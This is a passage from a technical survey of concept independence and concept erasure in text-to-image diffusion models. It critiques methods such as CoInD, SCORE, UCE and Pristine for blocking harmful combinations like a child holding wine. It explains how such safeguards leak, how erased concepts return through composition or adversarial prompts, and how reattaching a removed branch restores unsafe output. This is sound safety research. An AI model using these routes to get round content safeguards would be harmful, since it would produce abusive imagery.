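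The other problem arises even when the image shows every label clearly. Bradley and colleagues used rendered scenes, each containing a single object. Let $C_1$ mean "an object in the lower left" and $C_2$ "an object in the upper right". The image determines both labels, so they are exactly independent given the image. But no image in the data has both objects, so $p(X\mid C_1)$ and $p(X\mid C_2)$ are never both above zero, and their product is zero everywhere. When Bradley and colleagues tried to combine several locations this way, the sampler usually drew too few objects and sometimes none.

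Since real data with clear labels cannot violate the statement, any violation must come from the learned model or the measurement. Gaudi and colleagues found violations in diffusion models trained on coloured digits, even when every colour appeared equally often with every digit. The violations grew when colour and digit were correlated in the training data. They attribute the violations to this correlation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model that perfectly reproduced a correlated dataset would still satisfy the statement on clean images. The correlation does matter for noisy images, where the model must infer labels that are not visible. Their measurement used noise predictions from the middle of the denoising process, so it may have picked up some of this effect.

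Independence given the image does not limit how often a combination of concepts appears, which is the main point for safety. Gaudi and colleagues enforce this independence in training so that a model can generate combinations missing from its training data.

### When concept vectors add

Independence given the image also has a geometric form, which matters for methods that edit text vectors. Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied models like CLIP, which give each caption $x$ a vector $u_x$ and each image $y$ a vector $v_y$. They treat the inner product of the two as a log-probability, up to a constant:

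$$\log p(x,y)=u_x^{\top}v_y+c$$

Two factors, a person (child or adult) and a drink (wine or juice), give four captions. Trager and colleagues proved that each caption's vector is the sum of a person vector and a drink vector exactly when the two factors are independent given each image. The proof assumes the formula above, finitely many values for each factor, a caption for every combination of values, and image vectors that span the whole space.

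Both directions are short. If the vectors add, the exponential turns the sum into a product, and the probability splits into a factor for the person and a factor for the drink. In the other direction, if the probability splits, then

$$u_{\text{child, wine}}-u_{\text{child, juice}}-u_{\text{adult, wine}}+u_{\text{adult, juice}}$$

has an inner product of zero with every image vector. Since the image vectors span the space, this difference must itself be zero, which means the vectors add.

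In CLIP, the vector for an adjective-object pair is only approximately the sum of a vector for the adjective and one for the object. Trager and colleagues tested this on a collection of photographs labelled with such pairs. They replaced the vectors for 28,175 pairs with 360 vectors, one for each adjective or object, obtained by averaging. This raised accuracy at naming the pair from 7.7% to 11.5%, but on a collection of shoe photographs the same replacement lowered it from 12.4% to 10.8%. Their example of context changing a word's meaning is "a green house". When they averaged "green" over several objects, added the result to a vector for "house" and passed the sum to Stable Diffusion, "green" referred to the colour.

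This result has an awkward consequence for blocking a combination, although Trager and colleagues do not discuss it. If the vectors add exactly, then

$$u_{\text{child, wine}}=u_{\text{child, juice}}+u_{\text{adult, wine}}-u_{\text{adult, juice}}$$

UCE, the erasure method that replaces the key and value matrices, applies a linear map to text vectors. If a linear edit leaves the outputs for the three harmless captions unchanged, it must also leave the output for "child, wine" unchanged, because that output is the same sum and difference of the other three. The edit therefore cannot single out the harmful caption. In practice it has some room to do so, because real vectors do not add exactly and UCE works on the vectors of individual tokens, but that room shrinks as the concepts become more independent in this sense.

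### Independence of the benign part

Bradley and colleagues come closest to formalizing this statement, though their aim was to make composition work. They start from a background distribution $p_0$, such as pictures of an empty scene, and assign each concept $i$ its own non-overlapping set of pixels $M_i$. The distribution $p_i$, for concept $i$ alone, may differ from the background only on $M_i$, and under $p_i$ those pixels must be independent of the rest. The sets must also be independent of one another in the background. They call distributions that meet these conditions "factorized conditionals".

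They proved that adding scores then works, provided the sampler subtracts the score of the background instead of the score of all pictures. The result is

$$\hat p(x)=p_0(x|_{M_0})\prod_i p_i(x|_{M_i})$$

where $x|_{M_i}$ means the pixels of $x$ in the set $M_i$, and $M_0$ contains the pixels that belong to no concept. Each region looks exactly as it would if its concept were the only one requested. This is independence of the benign part, holding for every component at once, and the finished picture contains all the components. The best-understood case of this kind of independence is therefore a recipe for drawing combinations.

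In experiments with an empty background, the method placed several objects correctly in one scene, although each training picture had only one. The method did worse as the number of objects grew, partly because objects shadow and hide one another, so their pixels are not independent.

Few concepts occupy a fixed set of pixels, so Bradley and colleagues extended the theorem to abstract features, such as style and content. The extended theorem holds if some invertible transformation of the picture separates the features, even if nobody knows what that transformation is. It guarantees that the composed distribution is correct, but not that an ordinary diffusion sampler can draw from it. With SDXL, they successfully combined "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat". Combining a dog with a horse gave strange results, which they attribute to both prompts controlling the subject of the picture.

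### Independence from the erased concept

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, present a theory of erasure based on mutual information, which measures how much a picture reveals about whether the prompt named the concept:

$$I(C;X)=H(C)-H(C\mid X)$$

$H(C)$ is the uncertainty about $C$ before seeing the picture, and $H(C\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all prompts name the concept, $H(C)$ is 1 bit. The mutual information is then 1 bit if the picture always shows whether the prompt named the concept, and 0 if it gives no information about this.

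SCORE trains two networks against each other, with the goal of $I(C;X)=0$. A discriminator predicts from an image whether the prompt named the concept, and the image model is trained to make the discriminator fail. A penalty keeps the model's noise predictions close to the original on neutral prompts, and only the 5% of weights that most affect the adversarial training may change. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a separate detector scored 0.4% on the erased concepts after SCORE, compared with 6.1% after UCE and 15.2% after ESD.

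Zero mutual information differs slightly from independence from the erased concept. Prompts that mention dogs often mention leashes too, so even after a perfect erasure of dogs, a leash in the image is evidence that the prompt mentioned a dog. Zero mutual information would require the model to drop the leashes as well, while independence from the erased concept would let them stay because they belong to $C'$, the rest of the prompt.

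Fu and colleagues also offer a bound on how much of an erased concept can leak. Let $e^*$ be the error rate of the best possible discriminator. Their theorem is

$$I(C;X)\le\log\frac{1}{1-2e^*}$$

They conclude that leakage vanishes as the discriminator's error $e^*$ approaches 0.5, which is pure guessing. This is right, but their formula implies the opposite, because the bound is infinite at $e^*=0.5$ and zero at $e^*=0$, where the discriminator is always right.

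The proof applies Fano's inequality in the wrong direction. For a concept named in half of all prompts and a discriminator with error rate $e^*$, the inequality gives a minimum leakage of $1-H_b(e^*)$ bits, where $H_b(e^*)$ is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability $e^*$. At an error rate of 10%, at least 0.53 bits leak, while the printed formula allows at most 0.32. A correct upper bound is $1-2e^*$ bits, which falls to zero when the discriminator can only guess. This bound holds only for the best possible discriminator, and if the one that Fu and colleagues trained does no better than chance, it may just be weak.

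Fu and colleagues' most relevant claim here is that an erased concept cannot return in a combination. Their theorem assumes that $I(C;X)=0$ and that $C'$ is a concept independent of $C$. It concludes that $I(C;X\mid C')=0$, meaning that $X$ is independent of the erased concept given $C'$. The proof only asserts that $P(X\mid C,C')=P(X\mid C')$ "since $C$ contributes no information", so it assumes its conclusion. They add the condition that the concepts be "disentangled" only afterwards.

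Without that condition the theorem is false. A contrived counterexample is a model that draws a glass of wine if the prompt names both "wine" and "child", or neither, and an empty room otherwise. If each word appears in half of all prompts, independently of the other, the glass appears half the time whether or not the prompt names wine, so the mutual information between "wine" and the picture is zero. Yet every prompt that names both words produces wine, so the erased concept returns in the combination that was supposed to be safe.

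The chain rule for mutual information shows what is missing:

$$I(C;X)+I(C;C'\mid X)=I(C;C')+I(C;X\mid C')$$

The theorem's premises make $I(C;X)$ and $I(C;C')$ zero, which leaves $I(C;X\mid C')=I(C;C'\mid X)$. The right-hand side is zero exactly when $C$ and $C'$ are independent given the image, so the proof needs this form of disentanglement between the concepts in the prompt, given the picture the model draws from it. The absurd model violates this condition because if it draws a glass, the prompt named both concepts or neither. A model whose pictures always show whether the prompt named a child would satisfy the condition, and the theorem holds for such a model.

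In practice, erasure only gets the mutual information close to zero, which is a much weaker guarantee for rare combinations. Suppose half of all prompts name wine, one prompt in a thousand names a child, and the model draws wine only when the prompt names both. The average leakage would be at most 0.001 bits and the best discriminator would be right 50.05% of the time, even though every prompt for a child with wine would still succeed.

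The absurd model is also a counterexample to another of the theorems, that if no single concept carries information about the picture, several together carry none. In that model, neither word alone gives any information about the picture, but the two together determine it. Fu and colleagues tested SCORE on objects, celebrities, sexual content and artistic styles, but not on harmful combinations of harmless concepts. They acknowledge that composite prompts might still bring back traces of an erased concept.

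### Why blocking a combination requires dependence

There is a simple argument that independence cannot block a combination. It has four premises:

Premise 1: A picture is harmful whenever both components appear in it.

Premise 2: When a prompt names one component alone, $A$ appears in 98% of pictures and $B$ in 95%.

Premise 3: When a prompt names both, each component appears as often as it does alone.

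Premise 4: When a prompt names both, whether $A$ appears is independent of whether $B$ appears.

Conclusion: When a prompt names both, $0.98\times0.95\approx93\%$ of the pictures are harmful.

Giving up Premise 4 makes almost no difference. $A$ is missing from 2% of the pictures and $B$ from 5%, so at most 7% lack at least one of them, and both appear in at least 93%, however the failures overlap. A developer who accepts the first two premises and wants to block the combination has to give up Premise 3, which means that at least one component must appear less often because the prompt also names the other.

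The change also has to be large. For the two components to appear together in at most 1% of pictures, their individual rates must add up to no more than 101%, down from 193%. The model could keep $A$ at 98% and cut $B$ to 3%, or it could draw each in about half of the pictures.

Older models already do a little of this by accident. In the TwoHamsters audit, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a single requested concept 83.06% of the time. If each concept had appeared as reliably when two were requested together, at least 66% of those pictures would have contained both, but only 48.59% did. For SDXL, the same calculation gives at least 82%, and the actual figure was 76.78%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and CogView4 show no such shortfall.

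One reading of Zhang and colleagues' condition, $P(A\mid B)\approx P(A)$, applies it to all the pictures a model produces. Children would then be as common in pictures with wine as in pictures generally. They are presumably less common there now, so enforcing the condition would produce more pictures of children with wine.

Another reading covers prompts that name only $B$, and requires that $B$ not cause $A$ to appear. This goal is worthwhile and fits the paper's phrase "contextual triggering of risk", but it doesn't help with the benchmark's harmful prompts, which ask for both components. If the formula covers those prompts and each component keeps its usual rate, the 93% result applies.

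A defender of independence could reasonably reply that independence of the benign part concerns one component at a time, so it can still hold for the component the model keeps. If the model responds to "a child with wine" by drawing its usual child without the wine, the wine in the prompt has not changed the child.

The reply is correct, and it gives developers a useful standard, which is that removing one thing should leave the rest of the picture unchanged. But the statement fails when the roles are swapped, because the child in the prompt has changed how the model draws the wine. The formula $P(A\mid B)=P(A)$ cannot express this one-sided independence, because for two events in the same set of pictures it also implies $P(B\mid A)=P(B)$.

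### A child holding a glass of wine

Three hypothetical models receive the prompt "a child holding a glass of wine". The first draws both the child and the wine as usual. The second leaves out the wine whenever the prompt names a child, but draws it for adults. The third never draws wine for anyone. All three produce clear pictures and draw the child in the same way.

| Statement | Draws both | Leaves out wine if a child is named | Never draws wine |
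|---|---|---|---|
| Independence given the image | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Independence of the benign part, with the child as benign | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Independence of the benign part, with the wine as benign | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Independence from the erased concept, with wine erased | Fails | Fails | Holds |

Only the model in the middle achieves decoupling, because it keeps both concepts and blocks the combination. None of the statements is true of that model alone, since the two it satisfies also hold for the model that generates images of a child drinking wine.

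A better description of the middle model is that independence from the erased concept holds for children and fails for adults:

$$p(X\mid\text{wine},\text{child})=p(X\mid\text{child}),\qquad p(X\mid\text{wine},\text{adult})\neq p(X\mid\text{adult})$$

The effect of the word "wine" depends on who else is in the prompt, so the concepts are not independent.

In a real picture, even the assumption about the child is hard to apply. A child holding a glass has bent fingers and a raised arm, and the glass covers part of the hand. If $X_b$ includes the child's pose, any model that draws the glass properly violates independence of the benign part. If the pose is left out, the assumption doesn't cover what makes the picture harmful.

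Premise 1 is also too strict for this prompt. A picture of a child at a family dinner, beside an adult with a glass of wine, contains both components but is harmless. If the harm lies in the child holding the wine, a method could keep both components at their usual rates and change only who holds the glass. It would then need to act on the child, the wine and the holding together, because any two of them can appear in a harmless picture.

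## Training a model to treat concepts as independent

A developer can also try to make a model treat concepts as independent during training. The most direct attempt is CoInD, which Gaudi and colleagues designed to enforce independence given the image. They wanted models to draw combinations missing from the training data and succeeded to a fair extent, which is a problem for anyone hoping to block a combination.

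### Confounded training data

CoInD assumes a causal model of how images are produced. Each attribute $C_i$, such as hair colour, produces its own component of the image, and a function combines these components with everything else that affects the result. Gaudi and colleagues assume that the attributes vary independently in the world. In a training set, however, a hidden cause (a confounder), such as how someone chose the photographs, may make some combinations common and others rare or absent.

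Confounding changes what a model learns about a single attribute:

$$p_{\text{train}}(X\mid C_1)=\sum_{c_2}p(X\mid C_1,c_2)\,p_{\text{train}}(c_2\mid C_1)$$

The factor $p(X\mid C_1,c_2)$ describes what each combination of attributes looks like and is the same in the training set as in the world. The factor $p_{\text{train}}(c_2\mid C_1)$ describes how often each value of the other attribute accompanies $C_1$, and confounding distorts it. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) demonstrated this effect in *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* by removing all the blond women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Every remaining blond person was a man, so a model that learned "blond" perfectly would learn to draw blond men. An ordinary diffusion model trained on these pictures drew some blond women with beards.

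CoInD applies only to attributes that do not cause one another. A child and a glass of wine meet this condition poorly, since the main reason children seldom drink wine is that adults stop them. CoInD would still treat the rarity of such pictures as a flaw in the data to be corrected.

### The CoInD penalty

Let $p$ be the true distribution of images for some combination, and $p_\theta$ the distribution the model has learned for it. Let $q_\theta$ be the distribution that score addition assembles from the model's predictions for single attributes. Gaudi and colleagues want $q_\theta$ to be close to $p$. They measure closeness with the 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The triangle inequality splits it in two:

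$$W_2(p,q_\theta)\le W_2(p,p_\theta)+W_2(p_\theta,q_\theta)$$

The distance from $p$ to $p_\theta$ is at most a constant times the square root of $\mathcal L_{\text{score}}$, the usual diffusion loss, which makes the model match the training images. The distance from $p_\theta$ to $q_\theta$ is at most another constant times the square root of a second loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{CI}}$. This loss is new, and measures how far the model's prediction for a combination differs from the one that score addition would give. To save computation, CoInD picks two attributes $j$ and $k$ at random for each training example and penalises

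$$\mathcal L_{\text{CI}}=\mathbb E\,\big\|s(j,k)-s(j)-s(k)+s\big\|^2$$

where $s(j,k)$ is the score with both attributes in the request, $s(j)$ and $s(k)$ are the scores with one each, and $s$ is the score with neither. The full training loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{score}}+\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{CI}}$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty.

This loss drops the square roots because they made training unstable, so it is no longer the bound derived from the theory. When Gaudi and colleagues minimised that bound directly, 23% of the pictures were right on the hardest test with coloured digits, described below, compared with 52% for the simpler loss. The theory therefore motivates CoInD better than it explains how well the method works.

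Suppose that at one pixel the scores are 5 for "child with wine", 3 for "child", 2 for "wine" and 1 for an empty prompt. Adding "wine" raises the score by 1 on its own but by 2 beside "child", so the residual is $5-3-2+1=1$, and the penalty is also 1. If "child with wine" scored 4 instead, "wine" would add 1 in both cases and the residual would be $4-3-2+1=0$. The penalty is therefore zero only when each word has the same effect with or without the other.

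Decoupling requires the opposite. To keep wine away from children but not from adults, "wine" must have no effect when combined with "child", so the score for the combination would have to be 3. The residual is then $3-3-2+1=-1$, and training would push the score back up towards 4. A decoupled model can still satisfy independence given the image on clear pictures, as the child-and-wine comparison showed. But CoInD also applies the penalty to noisy pictures, and in a half-denoised picture the word "wine" normally changes the prediction.

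The penalty also has a useless solution in which the model ignores the prompt, making all four scores equal and the residual zero. Gaudi and colleagues observed this when they made $\lambda$ large, which made the attributes independent but produced images that didn't follow the prompt. They recommend choosing $\lambda$ so that the two losses have a similar influence on training.

### How the model reaches a missing combination

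CoInD computes the penalty only on training examples, so it never uses the missing combination itself. A small example from the paper's appendix explains how the model can learn to draw it anyway. Two attributes each take the value $-1$ or $+1$, and each combination produces a cloud of points around the matching corner of a square. The training data include the clouds around $(-1,-1)$, $(+1,-1)$ and $(-1,+1)$, but not $(+1,+1)$. If the residual is zero for the three combinations in the data, score addition gives

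$$s(+,+)=s(+,-)+s(-,+)-s(-,-)$$

The centres of the clouds add up in the same way to give the missing corner: $(1,-1)+(-1,1)-(-1,-1)=(1,1)$. Score addition with an ordinary model instead put a cloud between $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$.

If the three known corners are a child with juice, an adult with wine and an adult with juice, the missing corner is a child with wine. The sum that gives this corner from the other three is the same one that prevents a linear edit from singling out the harmful caption when CLIP's vectors add exactly. A developer who deleted every picture of a child with wine from the training data would still leave the model the three corners it needs to produce one.

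When a training set has no blond women, for example, the two losses conflict because the ordinary loss trains the model to treat "blond" as "blond man", while the penalty discourages this. This gives some reason to expect lower fidelity, and fidelity did fall in the experiments with portraits.

### Results on withheld combinations

Gaudi and colleagues measured conformity, the percentage of pictures in which a classifier finds every requested attribute. They requested combinations either by giving the model both attributes at once or by adding the scores for separate requests. Their two baselines were an ordinary diffusion model and LACE, which trains a separate model for each attribute and adds the models' scores.

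| Test | Type of request | LACE | Ordinary model | CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Added scores | 10.85 | 7.40 | 52.38 |
| Coloured digits | Both at once | – | 33.14 | 68.82 |
| Shapes3D | Added scores | 62.07 | 51.56 | 91.10 |
| Shapes3D | Both at once | – | 95.88 | 99.57 |
| CelebA, smiling men | Added scores | 24.20 | 10.55 | 8.79 |
| CelebA, smiling men | Both at once | – | 2.51 | 8.63 |

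All six rows cover only combinations missing from the training data. For the digits, each numeral appeared in at most two of ten colours, so the model saw 19 of the 100 combinations. The improvement there is large but uneven, as CoInD drew some of the missing combinations correctly more than 90% of the time and others almost never. In some of its failures, the colour came from a similar training combination. Shapes3D consists of simple rendered scenes with six attributes, including floor colour and object shape, and CoInD came close to solving it.

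The CelebA results are much less convincing. The paper reports that CoInD outperforms the baselines on both conformity and image quality, and that its gain with both attributes at once is more than fourfold. But the gain is 3.4-fold, from 2.51% to 8.63%, and when the scores are added, CoInD has the lowest conformity of the three methods. It has the best FID in that test, at 43.76 compared with 80.40 for LACE and 95.41 for the ordinary model, so its faces resembled real smiling men more closely, even though the classifier seldom detected both attributes. This may be partly because a smile takes up little of the picture. Some of CoInD's smiles were faint, and conformity rose when Gaudi and colleagues gave the score for "smiling" more weight.

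The result was much better when the training data excluded blond women instead of smiling men. Conformity for blond women rose from 41.33% with an ordinary model to 85.43% with CoInD.

Gaudi and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CelebA captions, again without smiling men. With the prompt "photo of a smiling male celebrity", conformity was 56.57% after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.57% with CoInD. Stable Diffusion's original training data presumably included many smiling men, which would explain the small difference. Generating images by adding the scores for "smiling" and "male" was a harder test, in which CoInD raised conformity from 14.19% to 49.15%.

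The method needs a fixed list of attributes and training images labelled with them, and adding a new value requires retraining. That is a serious restriction for a model that accepts any prompt. The architecture is less of an obstacle, because Gaudi and colleagues show algebraically that the same penalty can use velocities instead of scores, which would suit models such as FLUX.

### From withheld combinations to harmful ones

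No published study seems to have used CoInD's loss as a safety measure, so its effect on harmful combinations is an inference. The evidence suggests that it would make them more common. In five of the six rows above, a model trained with CoInD was better than an ordinary model at generating a combination missing from the training data. If a developer removed pictures of children with wine and then trained with CoInD, the training would probably undo the effect of the removal.

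Later work also treats missing combinations as something a model should supply. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) gives the example of biology, where researchers can't test every pairing of molecules, genes and cell types and would like a model to predict the rest. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) applies conditional independence to robot control so that a robot can handle new pairings of track shape and gate width.

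Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, found that removing one component from the training data gives limited protection when a model's weights are private and none when they are public. This is more drastic than removing only the combination, and they found that it also impairs related harmless concepts.

CoInD's loss is more promising for reducing attributes that the prompt didn't request. In one experiment, every digit appeared in every colour, but two colours were much more common than the rest for most digits. Gaudi and colleagues requested a 4 without naming a colour and measured the variety of colours as entropy, which for ten colours can be at most 3.32 bits. The ordinary model reached 1.71 bits and CoInD reached 2.63, so CoInD associated the 4 less strongly with its usual colours.

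Gaudi and colleagues put the experiment with blond women to practical use by generating 20,000 portraits, split equally among all combinations of gender and hair colour, and training a classifier on them to recognise blond hair. The classifier was 80.7% accurate on the group it handled worst, compared with 55.8% for one trained on portraits from an ordinary diffusion model. Overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.1%, which they attribute to the conflict between independence and fidelity.

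### Removing an unwanted association

In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) pursue the same goal without retraining the image model. They are concerned that details in a prompt can introduce a gender the prompt doesn't mention. Their main example is "an assistant wearing a pink hat", which Stable Diffusion 1.5 tends to draw as a woman. Methods that balance the genders for "an assistant" often fail once the hat is added.

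They begin by measuring where the association comes from. Each gender $k$ gets a prototype vector $p_k$, an average over 1,000 generated pictures. With $c_m$ as the vector for the occupation and $c_i$ as the vector for any word under consideration, the weight of that word is

$$w_{i,k}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(c_m,c_i)+\cos(p_k,c_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. A word counts for more if it resembles both the occupation and the gender. The bias adherence score compares the context's share of the total weight with one half:

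$$B_m=\max_k\left|\,0.5-\frac{\sum_{i\ne m}w_{i,k}}{\sum_i w_{i,k}}\right|$$

This is an odd measure of bias, because it indicates whether the association comes mainly from the occupation or the context, but not how strong it is. It also depends on how many words the context has. If "assistant", "pink" and "hat" had equal weights, the context's share would be two thirds and the score 0.17. Without "pink", the score would be 0. Still, the score seems useful as a starting point for the intervention, which did worse when Li and colleagues left it out.

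The intervention removes the gender direction $s_k$ from the vector $c$ of each chosen word:

$$c^*=c-\left(\frac{c\cdot s_k}{\|s_k\|^2}\right)s_k$$

For example, if $c=(3,4)$ and the gender direction is $(1,0)$, the new vector is $(0,4)$ and the removed part is $(3,0)$. During denoising, the program checks whether the unfinished picture leans towards one gender. If it does, the program mixes the other gender's removed part back into the prompt with a weight of 0.2 and adjusts the attention to the affected words. Li and colleagues call the method training-free, which is true of the image model, but the check relies on a small network that they trained on 1,000 images of each gender.

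The test prompts added clothes, objects and colours to occupations with known gender bias. The method reduced the average fairness discrepancy, where 0 means balanced genders, from 0.69 to 0.04. VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. FairQueue, an earlier method, achieved the same balance but lowered VQAScore to 0.45, and many of its pictures no longer showed the occupation. These are good results, but the fairness measure uses CLIP, whose text vectors the intervention edits, so ratings by people would be stronger evidence.

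The result is sensitive to which words are edited. Removing the "woman" direction from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone hardly changed the picture, probably because neighbouring words carry some of the same information. Removing it from the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced a man. Removing it from both phrases at once produced a hat and no person. Li and colleagues attribute this to the vector for "woman" also containing the idea of a human being, which is lost when the vector is subtracted too many times.

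The same thing could happen with a sensitive context. Subtracting "child" from "wine" might remove an association between them, but it could also remove whatever else the two vectors share. Even if the subtraction worked perfectly, users could still request both concepts by naming them in a prompt.

### Keeping unsafe knowledge in a separate branch

*Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to training by separating the model's parameters. The model learns from pictures that contain guns but stores what it learns about guns in a part that the developer can later remove. Deleting all those pictures from the training data would also remove what the model could learn from them about light, metal and how hands hold things.

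Each attention layer has three branches with their own weights: shared, safe and unsafe. A language model splits every caption in two. For "A dark assault rifle resting on sand", the unsafe branch receives "An assault rifle" and the shared branch receives "A dark object resting on sand". For a picture of a Chihuahua on grass, the breed goes to the safe branch and the rest to the shared one. The image representation $x$ then receives two updates:

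$$x\leftarrow x+\Delta x_{\text{shared}}+\Delta x_{\text{mode}}$$

where "mode" is the safe or the unsafe branch, depending on the picture. After training, the developer discards the unsafe branch.

For their main test, Rajan and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They treated 131 mostly dog-related classes as safe and the other 869, including teapots, as unsafe. They also trained on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images, where 11 restricted categories covered 38% of the images. The table compares Pristine with two models of the same kind, one trained on all the images and the other only on the safe ones. The ImageNet figures are for a model with joint attention.

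| Measure | All data | Safe data only | Pristine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: draws an unsafe class when asked | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet: FID on safe classes (lower is better) | 6.68 | 8.23 | 7.32 |
| CC12M: draws a restricted concept when asked | 29.06% | 0.11% | 1.63% |
| CC12M: prompt-following score on DPG-Bench | 84.21 | 79.30 | 82.31 |

Pristine recovers more than half of the lost quality in both tests, with a little leakage on CC12M. Extra parameters do not explain the gain, because a larger model trained only on safe data did no better than the smaller one. The separate branch also matters: when Rajan and colleagues only hid the names of unsafe objects in the captions, the model still generated those objects from descriptions 29.84% of the time, compared with 6.20% for Pristine. Against two kinds of adversarial prompt, the U-Net version of Pristine leaked 3.91% and 2.30% of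 the time, compared with 33.14% and 22.67% for the model trained on everything.

When UCE was applied to all 869 unsafe classes after training, 7% of requests for them still succeeded. Pictures of the safe classes also matched their prompts only about half as well as they did with Pristine. But Pristine needs the list of unsafe concepts before training starts, and Rajan and colleagues recommend using it in addition to later erasure. The developer also has to keep the unsafe branch private, since reattaching it let the model generate the unsafe classes again 62% of the time.

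Rajan and colleagues define an unsafe concept as a recognisable whole, such as Batman, rather than its parts, such as a mask, a cape and a suit. This sounds close to compositional unsafety, and a developer might try sending "child with wine" to the unsafe branch while keeping children and wine elsewhere. They did not test a pair like this, and one of their successful results suggests the approach would fail. Materials such as bronze were common among the unsafe classes and rare among the dogs, yet Pristine drew bronze dogs nearly as well as the model trained on everything. The retained branches had learned the material and the animal from different pictures and combined them.

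A model that had learned about children and wine from separate pictures could probably also combine them in one picture. In the CC12M test, Rajan and colleagues restricted children and infants as a whole category, which would prevent the combination only by giving up children as a subject.

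## What removing one concept does to the others

A developer could also block pictures of children with wine by erasing the concept of wine from the model, but the model would then be unable to generate pictures of adults with wine. Erasing one concept also usually changes pictures of others, often for the worse.

The common explanation is entanglement, meaning that two concepts share internal features, so changing one changes the other. Researchers infer this sharing from its effects. Let $r_B$ be the share of prompts for concept $B$ that produce a recognisable $B$, and $r_{B\setminus A}$ the same share after a developer erases $A$. The damage to $B$ is $r_B-r_{B\setminus A}$. A clumsy edit can damage every concept equally, so a positive difference does not establish entanglement. Greater damage to concepts close to $A$ than to distant ones would be better evidence.

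Removing one concept can damage a model's other outputs in three ways. Neighbouring concepts can degrade, as when a model trained to forget cats draws poor tigers. An attribute of the erased object can move to another object. The model can also lose some of its general ability to match attributes to objects, so that it mixes them up even in prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

### Neighbouring concepts

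In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 related concepts. It covers four relations: similar objects (cat and tiger), similar artists (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same broader class (goldfish and guppy) and familiar pairs (sun and moon). They erased one concept from each group in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used CLIP to classify pictures of the others.

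They compared UCE and ESD with three other methods. MACE fine-tunes a small add-on module for each concept, Receler trains small "eraser" modules against adversarial prompts, and AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder against such prompts.

| CLIP recognises | Original | UCE | ESD | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The erased object (lower is better) | 86.5% | 41.8% | 24.5% | 15.6% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
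| A similar object | 85.0% | 82.7% | 65.9% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| A similar artist | 69.0% | 61.0% | 40.3% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
| The other half of a pair | 88.5% | 86.1% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

UCE did the least damage to other concepts, but it left the erased object recognisable in 41.8% of pictures. Receler was the best at erasing but did the most damage to artists and pairs. It also cut recognition of concepts in the same broader class, such as the guppy, from 92.1% to 36.7%.

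Some methods accept a list of concepts to preserve, and Amara and colleagues tried extending it. When they erased "cat", adding "tiger" and "panther" to the list improved pictures of similar animals, while adding "house" and "boat" did not. But as the list grew, cats gradually reappeared in the pictures, as one would expect if cats and tigers share features. The evidence for this is example pictures rather than counts.

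*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of distance directly. Its Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) groups 79 everyday objects into 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt describes an object with one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, and any of these can be left out. This gives $4^3=64$ prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all.

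In tests of six concept-erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP's recognition of the concepts that should have survived fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Recognition fell most for the concepts closest to the erased one. For example, when UCE erased "cup", recognition of "wine glass" fell from 91% to 47%.

Erasing a broad concept does not reliably remove the narrower concepts it covers. Models edited to erase "vehicle" still drew cars and bicycles. In seven of the eleven classes, every edited model still drew the class's members more than 80% of the time. A developer who erased "alcohol" might therefore find that the model still draws wine. Erasing "cup", meanwhile, would accidentally damage the model's images of wine glasses.

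### Attributes that move

Saha and colleagues also used prompts with two objects, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". After erasing "bench", they checked whether the model generated a wooden bird. They call this attribute leakage, and it is a failure of binding.

The unedited model leaked the attribute in 35% of pictures. After erasure, leakage across the six methods ranged from 52% for UCE to 61% for SPM, which attaches a small adapter to the model for each erased concept. Colour leakage rose from 20% to between 46% and 50% across the four methods with separate figures for colour. Size leaked more often than colour, but it had already leaked in 55% of the unedited model's pictures. Some of the increase for size may also be an artefact, because a doughnut that no longer shares the picture with a couch can fill more of the frame and look large.

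Leakage could make a safety edit backfire. If a developer erases "knife" and a user asks for a cook and a bloody knife, the edit leaves "bloody" in the prompt, and the model might draw a bloody cook. This is a guess, because Saha and colleagues tested only sizes, colours and materials.

They looked for an explanation in the attention maps. In an ordinary model, the map for an object's name is concentrated when the object appears in the image and diffuse when it doesn't. After erasure they found the reverse. Attention for the name stayed concentrated when the edit had removed the object, and scattered over the background when the object still appeared. Across the six methods, more scattered attention was associated with less successful erasure.

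This correlation concerns failed erasure, not leakage. For leakage, Saha and colleagues show a few example maps. In one, the attention for "wooden" moves from the bench to the bird. This shift accompanies the leakage, but no experiment shows that it is the cause. Scattered attention also poorly explains the differences between methods. In the example maps, UCE and SPM both scattered the object's attention more than the other methods did, yet UCE leaked the least and SPM the most.

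A causal explanation is still plausible, since Hertz and colleagues changed pictures by changing the cross-attention maps. This could be tested directly by running the edited model with the original map for "wooden" and checking whether the bird stopped being wooden.

### Loss of binding

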